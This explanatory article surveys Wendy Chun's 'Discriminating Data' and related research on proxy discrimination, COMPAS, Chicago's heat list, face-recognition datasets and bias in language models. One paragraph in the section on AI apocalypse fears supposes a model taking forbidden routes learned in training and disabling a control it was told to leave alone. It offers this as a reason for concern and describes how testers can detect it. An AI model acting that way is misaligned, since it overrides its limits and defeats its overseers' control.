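# Wendy Hui Kyong Chun on recognition, proxies and discrimination in machine learning

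## Who Chun is and what "Discriminating Data" argues

Wendy Hui Kyong Chun (born 1969) is a media theorist who studies the social assumptions inside computer networks and machine learning. Chun's book *Discriminating Data*, which MIT Press published in 2021, is about programs that sort people, for example into safe and unsafe borrowers or likely and unlikely offenders. Chun argues that these programs still sort people by race, gender and sexuality after their makers remove those traits from the inputs, and that doing so improves their scores on the usual tests of accuracy. The title plays on the statistical sense of "discriminate", to separate one class of things from another, and the legal and ethical sense, to treat people unequally and wrongly.

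Chun's curriculum vitae lists a degree in systems design engineering and English from the University of Waterloo (1992) and a doctorate in English from Princeton (1999). Chun then spent almost two decades at Brown University and chaired the Department of Modern Culture and Media there. In 2018 Chun moved to Simon Fraser University in British Columbia and founded the Digital Democracies Institute there, which works on misinformation, polarization, abusive language and discriminatory algorithms. Three earlier books by Chun cover the internet as a technology of both freedom and control (*Control and Freedom*, 2006), software as a model for government and memory (*Programmed Visions*, 2011), and media that matter most once people stop noticing them (*Updating to Remain the Same*, 2016).

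Chun's engineering background shows in *Discriminating Data*. Its chapters include five short lessons on ideas from statistics, data analysis and physics, which the mathematician Alex Barnett handwrote in chalkboard style. Chun wants readers to know how the statistical tools work, and she does not condemn the tools themselves.

### The vocabulary, from a lender's model

An imaginary lender has records of 10,000 past loans. For each borrower, it has income, existing debt, years in the current job and postcode. Each of these inputs is a **feature**. The lender also knows whether each loan was "repaid" or "defaulted". This outcome is the **label**, the answer a program should learn to give. The lender sets aside 2,000 loans and uses the other 8,000, with their features and labels, as **training data**.

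Training means adjusting a set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model's output for those 8,000 borrowers comes close to what they did. In a simple model, each feature has one such number, called a weight. More debt raises the estimated chance of default, and more years in a job lower it. The lender then chooses a cut-off, say 10%, and applicants above it are labelled "high risk" and everyone else "low risk". A program that assigns cases to categories is called a **classifier**.

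The weights reflect **correlation**. Two things correlate when they vary together, so that knowing one improves a guess about the other. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 borrowers lived in a district called Northside, and that 400 of them (20%) defaulted, compared with 400 of the 8,000 borrowers elsewhere (5%). On the usual scale, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, living in Northside and defaulting correlate at about 0.22. Living in Northside is a poor guide to whether any one person will default, since four out of five Northside borrowers repaid, but it is still enough to push an estimate past the 10% cut-off. The correlation also doesn't explain why Northside borrowers defaulted more often.

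The last step is the **held-out test**, in which the lender runs the finished model on the 2,000 loans it set aside and compares the predictions with the recorded outcomes. If these loans have the same mix as the rest, 400 come from Northside and 80 of those ended in default. A model that gives every Northside borrower a 20% chance of default predicts 80 defaults there. A model that doesn't use postcode and gives everyone the overall average of 8% predicts 32, so it does worse on the test.

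### The argument in four steps

First, excluded traits return through proxies, features that stand in for something else. The lender never records race, but if most people in Northside are Black and most people elsewhere are white, a weight on postcode is partly a weight on race. Chun also uses zip codes as her example in the book's introduction, *How to Destroy the World, One Solution at a Time*.

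The training data is also a selective record of the past. Suppose the lender's officers used to charge Northside borrowers 12% interest and everyone else 6%. On a five-year loan of $10,000, Northside borrowers would pay about $222 a month instead of $193, and some who could have paid $193 would default. The records label them "defaulted" without giving the reason, and they leave out people whom the officers turned away. Engineers call labels like these "ground truth", a name that Chun disputes.

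The third step is the test. The 2,000 held-out loans came from the same officers at the same prices, so a model that marks Northside down passes and does better than one that treats the districts alike. Chun made this point in *Uncovering the Humanities in Data Science*, a Cogut Institute for the Humanities podcast episode from when the book was in copyediting. Programs that learn from a racist past make racist predictions, Chun said, and "they're not verified as correct unless they make racist predictions". This is accurate where past outcomes differed by race and the features carry the difference. It is not true of every model, because a held-out test gives better scores to whatever fits the records. Where past outcomes did not differ by race, a model that showed no difference would also score well.

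Finally, decisions based on the predictions help make them come true. The lender charges its "high risk" applicants 12%. Northside borrowers again pay $222 a month, some default again, and next year's records confirm the model. Chun said in the same conversation that networks "often put in place the world they imagine".

In a real case, Chicago's police department kept a "heat list" of the 420 people it considered most likely to kill or be killed, and officers visited those near the top. Chun's introduction cites a 2016 study by RAND researchers which found that the list did not reduce homicides, and reports that people on it became nearly three times more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The arrest figure is consistent with the fourth step but doesn't prove it. Police may have arrested people because the list drew attention to them, or the list may have picked out people they would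 have arrested anyway. The case of Robert McDaniel, who was on the list, is more telling. He had a single misdemeanor conviction, and came to the department's notice because a childhood friend, once arrested with him over marijuana, had been shot dead. McDaniel feared that the officers' visit to warn him of danger had itself put him in danger, because neighbors would take him for an informer and someone would attack him or his family.

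Chun does not think better data is the cure, because she locates prejudice "at the levels of procedure, prediction, and logic" as well as in the data. The introduction does not define each of the three, but the lender example suggests a plausible reading. The procedure is pricing loans by district at all. The prediction is treating the last decade's defaults as a forecast, when they could equally be a reason to change the prices. The logic is the underlying assumption that neighbors are alike enough for one person's record to count against another.

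Chun's main example of such an assumption is homophily, the principle in network science that similar people tend to form ties. Speaking to the Cogut Institute for the Humanities, Chun traced the term to research on white residents' attitudes in biracial but segregated housing projects just after the Second World War. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton, who did this research, also used the term heterophily for ties between unlike people, and their survey showed friendship to be more complicated than the principle suggests. Network scientists kept homophily and made it an axiom. If a recommendation system is built on the assumption that similar people form ties, filling the gaps in its data will not remove that assumption.

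### Hopeful ignorance

Chun uses the term "hopeful ignorance" for the belief that ignoring differences such as race will end discrimination. This belief leads people to expect a program to be fair because it lacks a column for race. In the introduction, Chun traces it to the early public internet. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, a cofounder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, issued a "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", in which he promised a world open to all without privilege or prejudice, where identities would have no bodies. Around the same time James Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, in *The Sovereign Individual*, promised a color-blind online economy in which nobody would see anyone else's race, age or looks. Chun points out that in the same book they disparage Black Americans and treat complaints of discrimination as excuses. Barlow's "we" left out the people of color who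 were already on the internet and valued it as a place for their own cultural and political life.

People then made the same promise about machine learning. According to Chun, Obama-era supporters of programs such as COMPAS, which some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, argued that a machine could not be racist if race was not among its inputs.

Chun concludes that ignoring race "amplifies" racism, but the four steps show only how a disparity can persist after a developer deletes the race column. To show that the disparity grows, someone would have to compare the model's results with those of the system it replaced. In the lender's case, the comparison would be with the gap in interest rates that the human officers had produced on their own. Most of the introduction's cases show a disparity persisting, not growing. Leaving race out also rules out the crudest kind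 of discrimination, a direct penalty for being Black, and Chun passes over this benefit quickly.

Chun also does not propose simply putting race back in. She argues in the introduction that face recognition programs that work better on Black faces will not solve the problem of discriminatory policing.

### Fears of an AI apocalypse

The introduction also discusses the fear that artificial intelligence will escape human control and end humanity. Chun attributes it to the way people imagine machines. Companies sell AI as a staff of servants (a chauffeur, a personal assistant, a domestic help) that only the rich could once afford. Earlier, Alan Turing jokingly called the servicewomen who operated the machines at Bletchley Park "slaves", and engineers long spoke of "master" and "slave" circuits. The word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labor, by way of Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*,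 in which the robots rise up and win.

Chun argues that people who picture technology as a slave will also picture it rising in revolt. She draws on Hegel's account of master and slave, in which the master's life and identity come to depend on the slave's work, so that greater mastery brings greater dependence. Chun sees this pattern in Stephen Hawking, who relied on software to speak. He praised how well it predicted his next words and, in the same period, warned that full AI could mean the end of the human race. Chun also offers a political explanation, that society is now so unequal that people find it "easier to imagine the end of humanity than the end of injustice or capitalism".

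This is persuasive as a history of images, but it doesn't settle whether the fear is justified, and there is a reason to worry that doesn't depend on ideas about masters and slaves. Developers train a model to score well on some measure, then give it a task and some limits. If a forbidden route to the goal would have scored higher in training, the model may have learned to take such routes, even without resentment or a wish to be free. Testers can check whether a particular model does this by recording its instructions and comparing them with a log of the commands it issues. A log showing that a model disabled a control it was told to leave alone would be a reason for concern regardless of what Hegel or Čapek wrote.

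This mechanism is close to Chun's account of the lender, whose model also does well on a measure that differs from what people need from it. Chun's explanation is more convincing as an answer to why films and public warnings dwell on rebellion when programs that price loans or list suspects are already doing harm.

### The lectures on language models

Chun has since turned to large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Versions of one lecture, "Large Language Models and the Returns of Critical Theory", took Chun to Copenhagen in June 2025, to Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) that October and to Leuphana University in Lüneburg, Germany, in July 2026. ("Critical theory" here covers the traditions in philosophy and literary study that examine how language and culture carry power.)

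All the versions reject the usual division of labor, in which engineers build a system and the humanities supply the ethics afterwards. The Copenhagen abstract, *LLMS and the Returns of Critical Theory*, calls this formula "increasingly bankrupt". VCU's *Humanities and AI* (2025) objects that it reduces the humanities to a few moral philosophers, such as Kant and Mill, and lets technology companies pass their own responsibility to others. Chun had already told the Cogut Institute for the Humanities that there is no need to add social theory to technology because it already contains some, usually bad, and gave homophily as the example.

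The lectures draw parallels between critical theory and the engineering of language instead of adding ethics to the engineering. The VCU abstract names two parallels but doesn't explain them, so the explanations here are the standard ones from each field. The first is the idea that value comes from difference. In structural linguistics, a word gets its meaning from its contrasts with other words, and a language model likewise represents a word by numbers that matter only in relation to the numbers for other words. The second is the passage between latent and manifest. Freud looked for a latent wish behind a dream's manifest content, while engineers use "latent space" for the internal numerical representation from which a model produces its visible output.

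By 2026 the emphasis had moved towards writing. Leuphana University's *Large Language Models and the Returns of Critical Theory* (2026) describes the models as "a posthuman writing technology" and says it will draw on theories of literacy, which explain how reading and writing affect people and societies. The university's report, *Large Language Models in Focus* (2026), presents the humanities as necessary to explain how the models work and why they succeed. That is a bigger claim than any about ethics. Engineers could test it by checking whether literacy theory predicts model behavior that their own methods miss, but neither the abstract nor the report gives an example of such a prediction.

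Chun's short essay "Our Cruel Crude Techne?", published on the blog of the journal *Critical Inquiry* in May 2025, begins with the open cruelty of current public life. Her examples range from online trolls to books that warn Christians against "toxic empathy" for immigrant families. She writes that "we've moved from a moment of masochism to one of sadism".

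## How a classifier can sort people by race or gender without being given either

Segregation makes a person's address and school correlate with race, so they can act as proxies for it. If the recorded label also differs by race, a model trained for accuracy will give weight to these proxies, and much of race's influence will remain even if the race column is deleted.

Suppose two groups, A and B, have 100 people each, living across two postcodes. Police records show that 40% of A and 20% of B were re-arrested within two years, and each group's rate is the same in both postcodes. A court wants to predict re-arrest from postcode alone.

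| | Members of A | Members of B | Recorded re-arrests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode 1 | 80 | 20 | 32 + 4 = 36 | 36% |
| Postcode 2 | 20 | 80 | 8 + 16 = 24 | 24% |

With a threshold of 30%, the model flags everyone in postcode 1 and nobody in postcode 2, so it flags 80% of A and 20% of B. A's recorded re-arrest rate is twice B's, but the model flags A four times as often because the threshold turns a 12-point difference between postcodes into a yes or a no. The model also wrongly flags 48 of the 60 members of A who had no re-arrest (80%), compared with 16 of the 80 such members of B (20%).

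The argument holds only if the postcodes are segregated and the two groups' recorded re-arrest rates differ. If each postcode held 50 people from each group, both postcodes would have a re-arrest rate of 30%, and postcode would not help predict re-arrest. The same would be true if both groups had a re-arrest rate of 30%.

Features less obvious than a postcode can also indicate a protected trait. DeDeo (2016), in *Wrong side of the tracks*, points out that women are more likely than men to be under five feet tall, and that national origin can affect where people shop and how they use electricity. In a subtler example, a scholarship program that finds fit teenagers do well later might take fitness as a sign of persistence, even though fitness partly reflects access to a playground, which reflects family wealth.

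### What counts as a proxy

Almost any feature correlates slightly with race, so correlation alone is too weak a test for a proxy. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) require that something the program computes be strongly associated with the protected trait and also influence the output. It influences the output if changing it can change the decision while the other inputs stay fixed.

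They illustrate this with a bank that lends by zip code in a town with two mostly white and two mostly Black zip codes. If the bank approves the two white zip codes, it uses a proxy for race. If it approves one white and one Black zip code, it doesn't use a proxy, even though it could have worked out applicants' race from the same data. A more devious bank approves the white zip codes and also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably refuse. Approvals then no longer correlate with race, but a step inside the program still does. An auditor who sees only the bank's decisions can miss this, so the test requires access to the program.

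The association has to run in both directions, so that the proxy predicts the trait and the trait predicts the proxy. Otherwise nearly every model would fail, since a large enough set of features taken together will predict almost any trait. For imperfect proxies, Datta and colleagues measure the association between a quantity X and a trait Z as

1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z)

where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty left about X once Z is known, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about the two together. The result is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 for a perfect proxy. They measure influence as the chance that the decision changes when a random person's value replaces the real one. In the postcode example the association is only about 0.16, even though a guess at someone's group from their postcode would be right 80% of the time. The influence is 0.5. Someone still has to decide how high the two numbers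 must be before the postcode counts as a proxy.

A program that meets the test isn't necessarily discriminatory in the legal or ethical sense. US law does not treat hairstyle as a proxy for race, because people choose it, and a business need can excuse the use of other proxies. Datta and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether the use of a proxy is discriminatory. Chun takes a similar view in the interlude on proxies in *Discriminating Data* (2021), where she calls them neither inherently innocent nor inherently guilty.

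### Chicago's heat list

The first version of Chicago's list, issued in March 2013, had 426 names. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), the RAND evaluation that Chun cites, describes a model with two inputs. One was the number of people who had been arrested with the subject and later became homicide victims. The other was the number of such victims who were one step removed, having shared a co-arrestee with the subject. Chun writes that the police counted a co-arrest regardless of when it happened, but the model included only co-arrests from the previous five years and gave recent ones more weight.

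Chun argues that race did not need to be an input because Chicago's residential segregation had already supplied it. The evaluation's figures support this. Black people made up 77% of the list but only about a third of the city's residents. They also made up 77.5% of the 17,754 other arrestees who had at least one tie to a homicide victim. Ranking people by their ties therefore did not visibly increase the disparity, which already existed among arrestees with such ties.

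Saunders and colleagues measured the list's effects by comparing the people on it with similar arrestees who were not. Listed people were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide. Chun cites a 2.88-fold increase in shooting arrests, which is based on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. The police told the researchers that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. That supports Chun's view that a prediction can shape the records that later seem to confirm it. Chun also suggests that the program may have provoked violence. The researchers found no convincing evidence of this, but they could not rule it out, partly because four of the nine arrests had no date for the shooting.

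The police had apparently dropped co-arrest ties from the later version that Posadas (2017) analyzed in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, using data obtained by the *Chicago Sun-Times*. Age accounted for about 89% of the variation in its scores. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), everyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges. Gunshot victims whom the police had never arrested received none. The demographic makeup of the scored population therefore matched that of arrests in the city. Race entered these later versions mainly through the decision to score arrestees, so examining the formula's weights would not have revealed it. The department ended the program in November 2019.

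### COMPAS and the dispute over error rates

Chun's other main case is COMPAS, a program courts use to predict reoffending. She notes that its inputs include the histories of the defendant's friends and family, and whether the official filling in the form suspects the defendant of belonging to a gang.

In *Machine Bias* (2016), the ProPublica journalists Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues examined the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, then checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had received a low score.

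Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that its scores meant the same thing for both races. Of the defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants later reoffended. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, then proved that an imperfect model cannot in general satisfy both standards when the groups' recorded rates differ.

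To see why, suppose a better model flags three quarters of the people who are re-arrested in each of groups A and B, and 60% of the people it flags in each group are re-arrested. In A it flags 50 people, of whom 30 are re-arrested and 20 are not. Those 20 are a third of the 60 members of A who are not re-arrested. In B it flags 25 people, of whom 15 are re-arrested and 10 are not. Those 10 are an eighth of the 80 members of B who are not re-arrested. Flagged people are equally likely to be re-arrested in both groups, but people who are not re-arrested are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to A.

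ProPublica's error rates don't prove that COMPAS uses a proxy for race, because unequal records alone can produce unequal error rates. Datta's test also requires showing that some race-related quantity changes the score. Chun reports a related criticism from data scientists, that age and "dirty data" explained the scores better than race-based proxies did.

### A proxy for race or a proxy for racism

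Chun replies to the data scientists that age at first arrest and dirty data are "arguably proxies for racism, if not race". Suppose two boys each carry marijuana once a week from the age of 14. Police stops catch the first boy one time in 50 in his neighborhood, and the second boy one time in 500 in his. On average, the first boy is first arrested after about a year and the second after nearly ten. A model that treats an early first arrest as a sign of risk will rate the first boy as more dangerous, although the two behaved identically. It would rate a white boy living on the first boy's street the same way, because age at first arrest reflects how the police treat a place.

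This changes what the remedy would be. Someone looking for proxies for race will remove features until the output no longer correlates with it. Chun thinks this approach "presumes that racism naturally stems from visible difference", as if unequal treatment would stop once nobody could see race. If early arrest is a proxy for racism, the remedy is to change the policing. But Chun is right to say "arguably", because early arrest may also reflect real differences in behavior. Datta's test cannot separate the two explanations, because it measures an association with race and not its cause. To do that, researchers would have to compare arrests with data the police don't produce, such as surveys in which people report their own offenses.

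Race labels also have a history. For *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hanna, Denton and colleagues asked Larson how Broward County had decided each defendant's race, and he did not know. They argue that researchers should treat race as something institutions produce rather than as a fixed attribute like height.

### From pattern discrimination to pattern recognition

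In the chapter "Recognizing Recognition", Chun writes that "before there was pattern recognition, there was pattern discrimination". A program can recognize a face as belonging to a type only after someone has drawn a boundary between that type and others. Chun thinks "recognition", the friendlier word, hides this sorting. In politics, to recognize people means to accept their identity or claims as valid.

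Her main technical example is the linear discriminant, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936. It combines several measurements into one score that separates two groups as well as possible. If m₁ and m₂ are the groups' average measurements and S describes how measurements vary within the groups, Fisher's method chooses the weights w that maximize

(wᵀ(m₁ − m₂))² / (wᵀSw)

The ratio is the squared gap between the groups' average scores divided by the variance of scores within the groups. Suppose two skull measurements vary independently. On the first, the groups' averages differ by 2 mm and the standard deviation is 2 mm, so the ratio is 4/4 = 1. On the second, the averages differ by 1 mm and the standard deviation is 0.5 mm, so the ratio is 1/0.25 = 4. The second measurement separates the groups better, despite the smaller difference, and gets more weight. The best combination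 of the two has a ratio of 5.

Fisher's own example used three species of iris, but he published the paper in the *Annals of Eugenics* while he was Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London. He opened it by noting that colleagues had already applied the idea to human jaws and skulls. Francis Galton, for whom the chair was named, developed correlation and regression while studying heredity, and wanted to breed a better population. He also overlaid photographs of faces to reveal what he thought were human types. Some methods used in face recognition, including Fisher's, come directly from this work. Neural networks also draw on models of nerve cells from the 1940s and 1950s, so Chun's history covers only part of the field.

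### Sexual orientation from photographs

Chun opens the same chapter with a study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images* (2018). They collected 35,326 photographs of 14,776 white Americans from a dating site and inferred each person's orientation from the sex of the partners they sought. They used an existing face-recognition network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, then trained a simple classifier on those numbers to distinguish gay people from straight people.

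In the test, the program compared photographs of a gay person and a straight person and had to identify which was gay. With one photograph of each, it was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five of each, it was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

Guessing which of two people is gay, when one of them certainly is, is much easier than picking gay people out of a crowd. Suppose a program classifies 80% of gay men and 80% of straight men correctly when it sees them one at a time. In a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, it will flag 56 gay men and 186 straight men as gay, so fewer than a quarter of the men it flags are gay. Chun objects that Wang and Kosinski gave no accuracy figures for faces without a comparison image, but they did report a simulation of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, in which 47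 of the 100 highest scorers were gay.

What the program detected is also disputed. Wang and Kosinski favored a theory that hormones before birth shape both the face and sexual orientation, and argued that results from white faces should therefore hold for other races. Chun points out that the predictive features included facial hair and eye makeup, and that a choice between gay and straight leaves out everyone who is neither. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell surveyed 8,000 Americans for *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018), and found that gay and straight people differed in makeup, glasses, beards and the angle of their selfies.

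John Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) confirmed that sexual orientation could be predicted from dating photographs, with an accuracy of 68% for men and 77% for women on 20,910 new photographs. Accuracy was still 63% for men and 72% for women when the photographs were too blurred to show facial features. Dating photographs clearly carry information about orientation, but the results don't show that it comes from the shape of the face. The source matters less for the proxy argument, since an employer could misuse a prediction based on grooming just as easily.

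### Whether the eugenic origin matters

Fisher's formula separates irises whatever Fisher believed about people, and a hospital can use it to tell two kinds of tumor apart. These uses would be a good reply to the claim that correlation is tainted because eugenicists invented it, but Chun denies making that claim. The history matters, she writes, "not because it predisposes all uses of correlation towards eugenics", but because correlation works by making the future match a selected past.

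A predictive model fitted to selective records would have the same fault if Galton had never lived, but the history adds a warning about categories. Someone has to name the groups before Fisher's method can separate them, and the method will find the best boundary between any two groups, whether or not the division makes sense. Galton assumed there were racial types, and Wang and Kosinski assumed there were two sexual orientations. In both cases, success at separating the groups can look like evidence that they are natural kinds.

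### Models that use race openly

In the postcode example, adding race to the model's inputs would widen the gap between the groups, even though leaving it out doesn't remove its influence. A model given everyone's group would predict 40% for each member of A and 20% for each member of B, so the 30% threshold would flag all of A and none of B. Ignoring group membership here narrows the gap from 100 percentage points to 60, which counts against Chun's general claim that ignoring race amplifies racism.

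Race or sex can improve a prediction when the other features predict the outcome differently in different groups. DeDeo imagines two groups of transplant patients who are prone to different complications, so knowing a patient's group helps doctors choose well within each. Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson found a real case in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (2024), which used records from 77,836 adults. A family history of colorectal cancer predicted the disease less well for Black participants, possibly because their records were less complete. A model without race underestimated their risk. Adding race put more of them in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

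Similarly, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel showed in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that women in Broward County reoffended less often than men with the same COMPAS score, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. But including race in a medical formula can also do harm. For years, a standard US equation for kidney function raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, which could delay their placement on a transplant list. A national task force recommended a version without race in 2021.

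Chun objects to inclusion mostly because of how the models are used. The cancer model leads to screening, which patients want, while a more accurate model of arrests can send more police to the same streets. Benthall and Haynes (2018) add in *Racial categories in machine learning* that a race-aware system reinforces the categories it uses, while a race-blind one reproduces the inequality between them. They propose that developers look for segregation directly, in where people live and whom they know, and correct for it. Hanna and colleagues doubt that this avoids the problem, because people will read the new groups as races anyway and a measure built on housing may not fit courts or schools.

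### Names and dialect in language models

A language model can pick up race or gender from text that mentions neither. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with names assigned at random to signal race and gender. Among equally qualified candidates, the models scored women higher and Black men lower. They estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. The penalty for Black men fits the proxy argument, but the advantage for women is harder to explain as a simple repetition of past hiring.

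Dialect had a stronger effect in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. They gave models matched texts in African American English and standard American English, and asked about the speakers without mentioning race. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of these speakers and 22.8% of speakers of standard American English. Some of the same models described Black people favorably when asked about them explicitly. Training had improved what the models wrote about race but left their response to dialect, a proxy for race, largely unchanged. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

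### Disparate-impact law

US discrimination law has two main routes for such cases. Disparate treatment covers intentional use of a protected trait. Disparate impact covers a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more and that the employer or lender cannot justify by a business need. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company whose high-school diploma requirement excluded many more Black workers than white ones and had little to do with performance in the jobs. Disparate impact suits the proxy argument well because a developer may never have intended to use the proxy that a model finds.

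On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. That December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money. The order repealed no statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted it for housing in 2015, so people can still sue on their own. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed a nationwide group of job applicants over 40 to proceed together against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applications. They allege that the software disadvantaged older people, and they do not have to prove that Workday intended this.

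## How training data is selected, and why Chun denies that it is ground truth

Engineers call the labels they treat as correct "ground truth". The term comes from aerial mapping, where a surveyor visits a place to check what a photograph of it seems to show. A deep fake is an image or recording that a neural network has generated to look real. Chun equates the two, writing "ground truth = deep fake" in the introduction, chapter 1 and the coda.

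In *How to Destroy the World, One Solution at a Time*, Chun denies that training data is ground truth because it is a product of "curation", not because someone has forged it. People decide whom to record, what to measure, who assigns the labels and what to throw away, so a model that reproduces the records perfectly reproduces something people made. Chun's example is faces that a neural network generated after training on photographs of celebrities. Chun concludes in the coda that existing archives "can never serve as 'ground truth'", because they are limited and biased.

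### Celebrities and students

Chun says that face recognition programs have traditionally learned from Hollywood celebrities and university undergraduates. She is largely right about celebrities in the public datasets. According to *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022), VGGFace contains 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people listed on the film website IMDb, and MS-Celeb-1M contains ten million photographs of 100,000 celebrities. These datasets used celebrities because a program that learns to tell people apart needs many correctly labelled photographs of each person, and the web supplies these mainly for famous people. *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* (2014), which introduced the dataset CASIA-WebFace, calls collecting and naming random faces from the internet "nearly an impossible mission".

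The second half fits an older period, when researchers photographed whoever was on campus. The Face Recognition Grand Challenge of the mid-2000s, for example, used volunteers at the University of Notre Dame, most of them aged 18 to 22. Neither half covers the private collections that companies use to train their products.

CASIA-WebFace started with celebrities born between 1940 and 2014 and dropped anyone without a main photo on IMDb, which left 38,423 people and 903,304 images. Its makers then ran a face detector and discarded the 59,178 images in which it found no face. If the detector missed dark faces more often, this step removed them at a higher rate, and a test on the remaining images could not reveal the loss. The finished dataset has 10,575 people, according to *Dataset Cleaning* (2020).

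*WebFace260M* (2022) describes a much larger collection that also began with lists of celebrities. Its makers downloaded 200 images for each person in the top tenth of their list and 25 for each person in the bottom 40%, so the top tenth supplied about 31% of the images. *Automatically Building Face Datasets of New Domains from Weakly Labeled Data* (2016) reports that most of the celebrities in such collections were Western and that models trained on these collections did worse on East Asian faces.

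A labeling company marked each of the 202,599 celebrity photographs in the CelebA dataset yes or no for 40 attributes, including "male", "young" and "attractive". A program that scores well on "attractive" has learned to predict the opinions of that company's staff. A name is a different kind of label, because a photograph either shows a given actor or doesn't. The MS-Celeb-1M dataset contains many wrong names, but other researchers have corrected some of them.

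### Shirley cards and Lenna

Chun cites two precedents for treating white faces as the default. From the 1950s, Kodak sent photo labs reference pictures of a white woman, called "Shirley cards" after an early model. Technicians adjusted their printers until the woman's skin looked right, and darker skin often came out with little detail. The second precedent is "Lenna", a picture of a white model, Lena Forsén, that engineers at the University of Southern California scanned from a 1972 issue of *Playboy*. It became a standard image for testing compression and other image processing.

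The Shirley card is a closer parallel to training data than Lenna is, because technicians tuned equipment to the card much as developers tune a model to its training data. Exposure still affects face recognition, and *FRTE Demographics*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition programs, lists underexposure of dark-skinned people among the causes of missed matches. Lenna shows whom engineers thought of as an ordinary subject, but one test picture probably did little to make later programs fail on darker faces.

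### Two tests from 2018

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Most people in the existing test collections had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. IBM's program had the widest gap. It misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, 12.0% of darker-skinned men, 7.1% of lighter-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men.

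The same year, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition program to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The program wrongly matched 28 members. People of color made up 39% of the false matches but 20% of Congress, so the program mismatched about one in ten members of color and one in 25 of the others. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence setting of 80%, when the company advised police to use a higher one.

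One of the 28 was John Lewis, a leader of the civil rights movement. Police had arrested Lewis many times, but the program matched him to someone else's arrest photograph, and would have done so whatever his own record was. *How to Destroy the World, One Solution at a Time* therefore reads too much into the match by treating it as insight into how US law criminalized lawful protesters.

### Current error rates

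Those figures are out of date, and guessing gender is a different task from identifying a person. In a typical automated search, a program scores how similar a photograph is to every face in a database and returns those that score above a threshold. A false negative is a failure to return the right person, and a false positive is a match to the wrong one.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) uses an invented database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men to show how small error rates add up. The program wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million. If police search for a woman who isn't in the database, the chance of a false match is about 18%. For a man it is 0.8%, even though the database holds four times as many men.

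In its real tests, NIST finds that the leading programs are very accurate but still make more errors for some groups than for others. With some exceptions, false positives are more common for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and very young. One program wrongly matched young Polish men about once in 16,000 comparisons, and Nigerian women over 65 once in 72.

The size of the gap between groups depends heavily on the program. In one of NIST's examples, no group had more than three times the false positive rate of East European women. In another, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high as for East European women. The database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which gave the program more chances to make a mistake, but the ratio is still about 60 after adjusting for this. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic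 disparities*, reports that the gaps also persisted in NIST's newer results for one-to-one comparisons.

### Police records

A crime enters police data only if someone reports it or an officer notices it, and an officer then decides how to record it. In recent years, the US government's survey of crime victims has found that police never hear about more than half of violent crimes. Drug possession usually has no victim to report it, so records of it depend heavily on where officers look.

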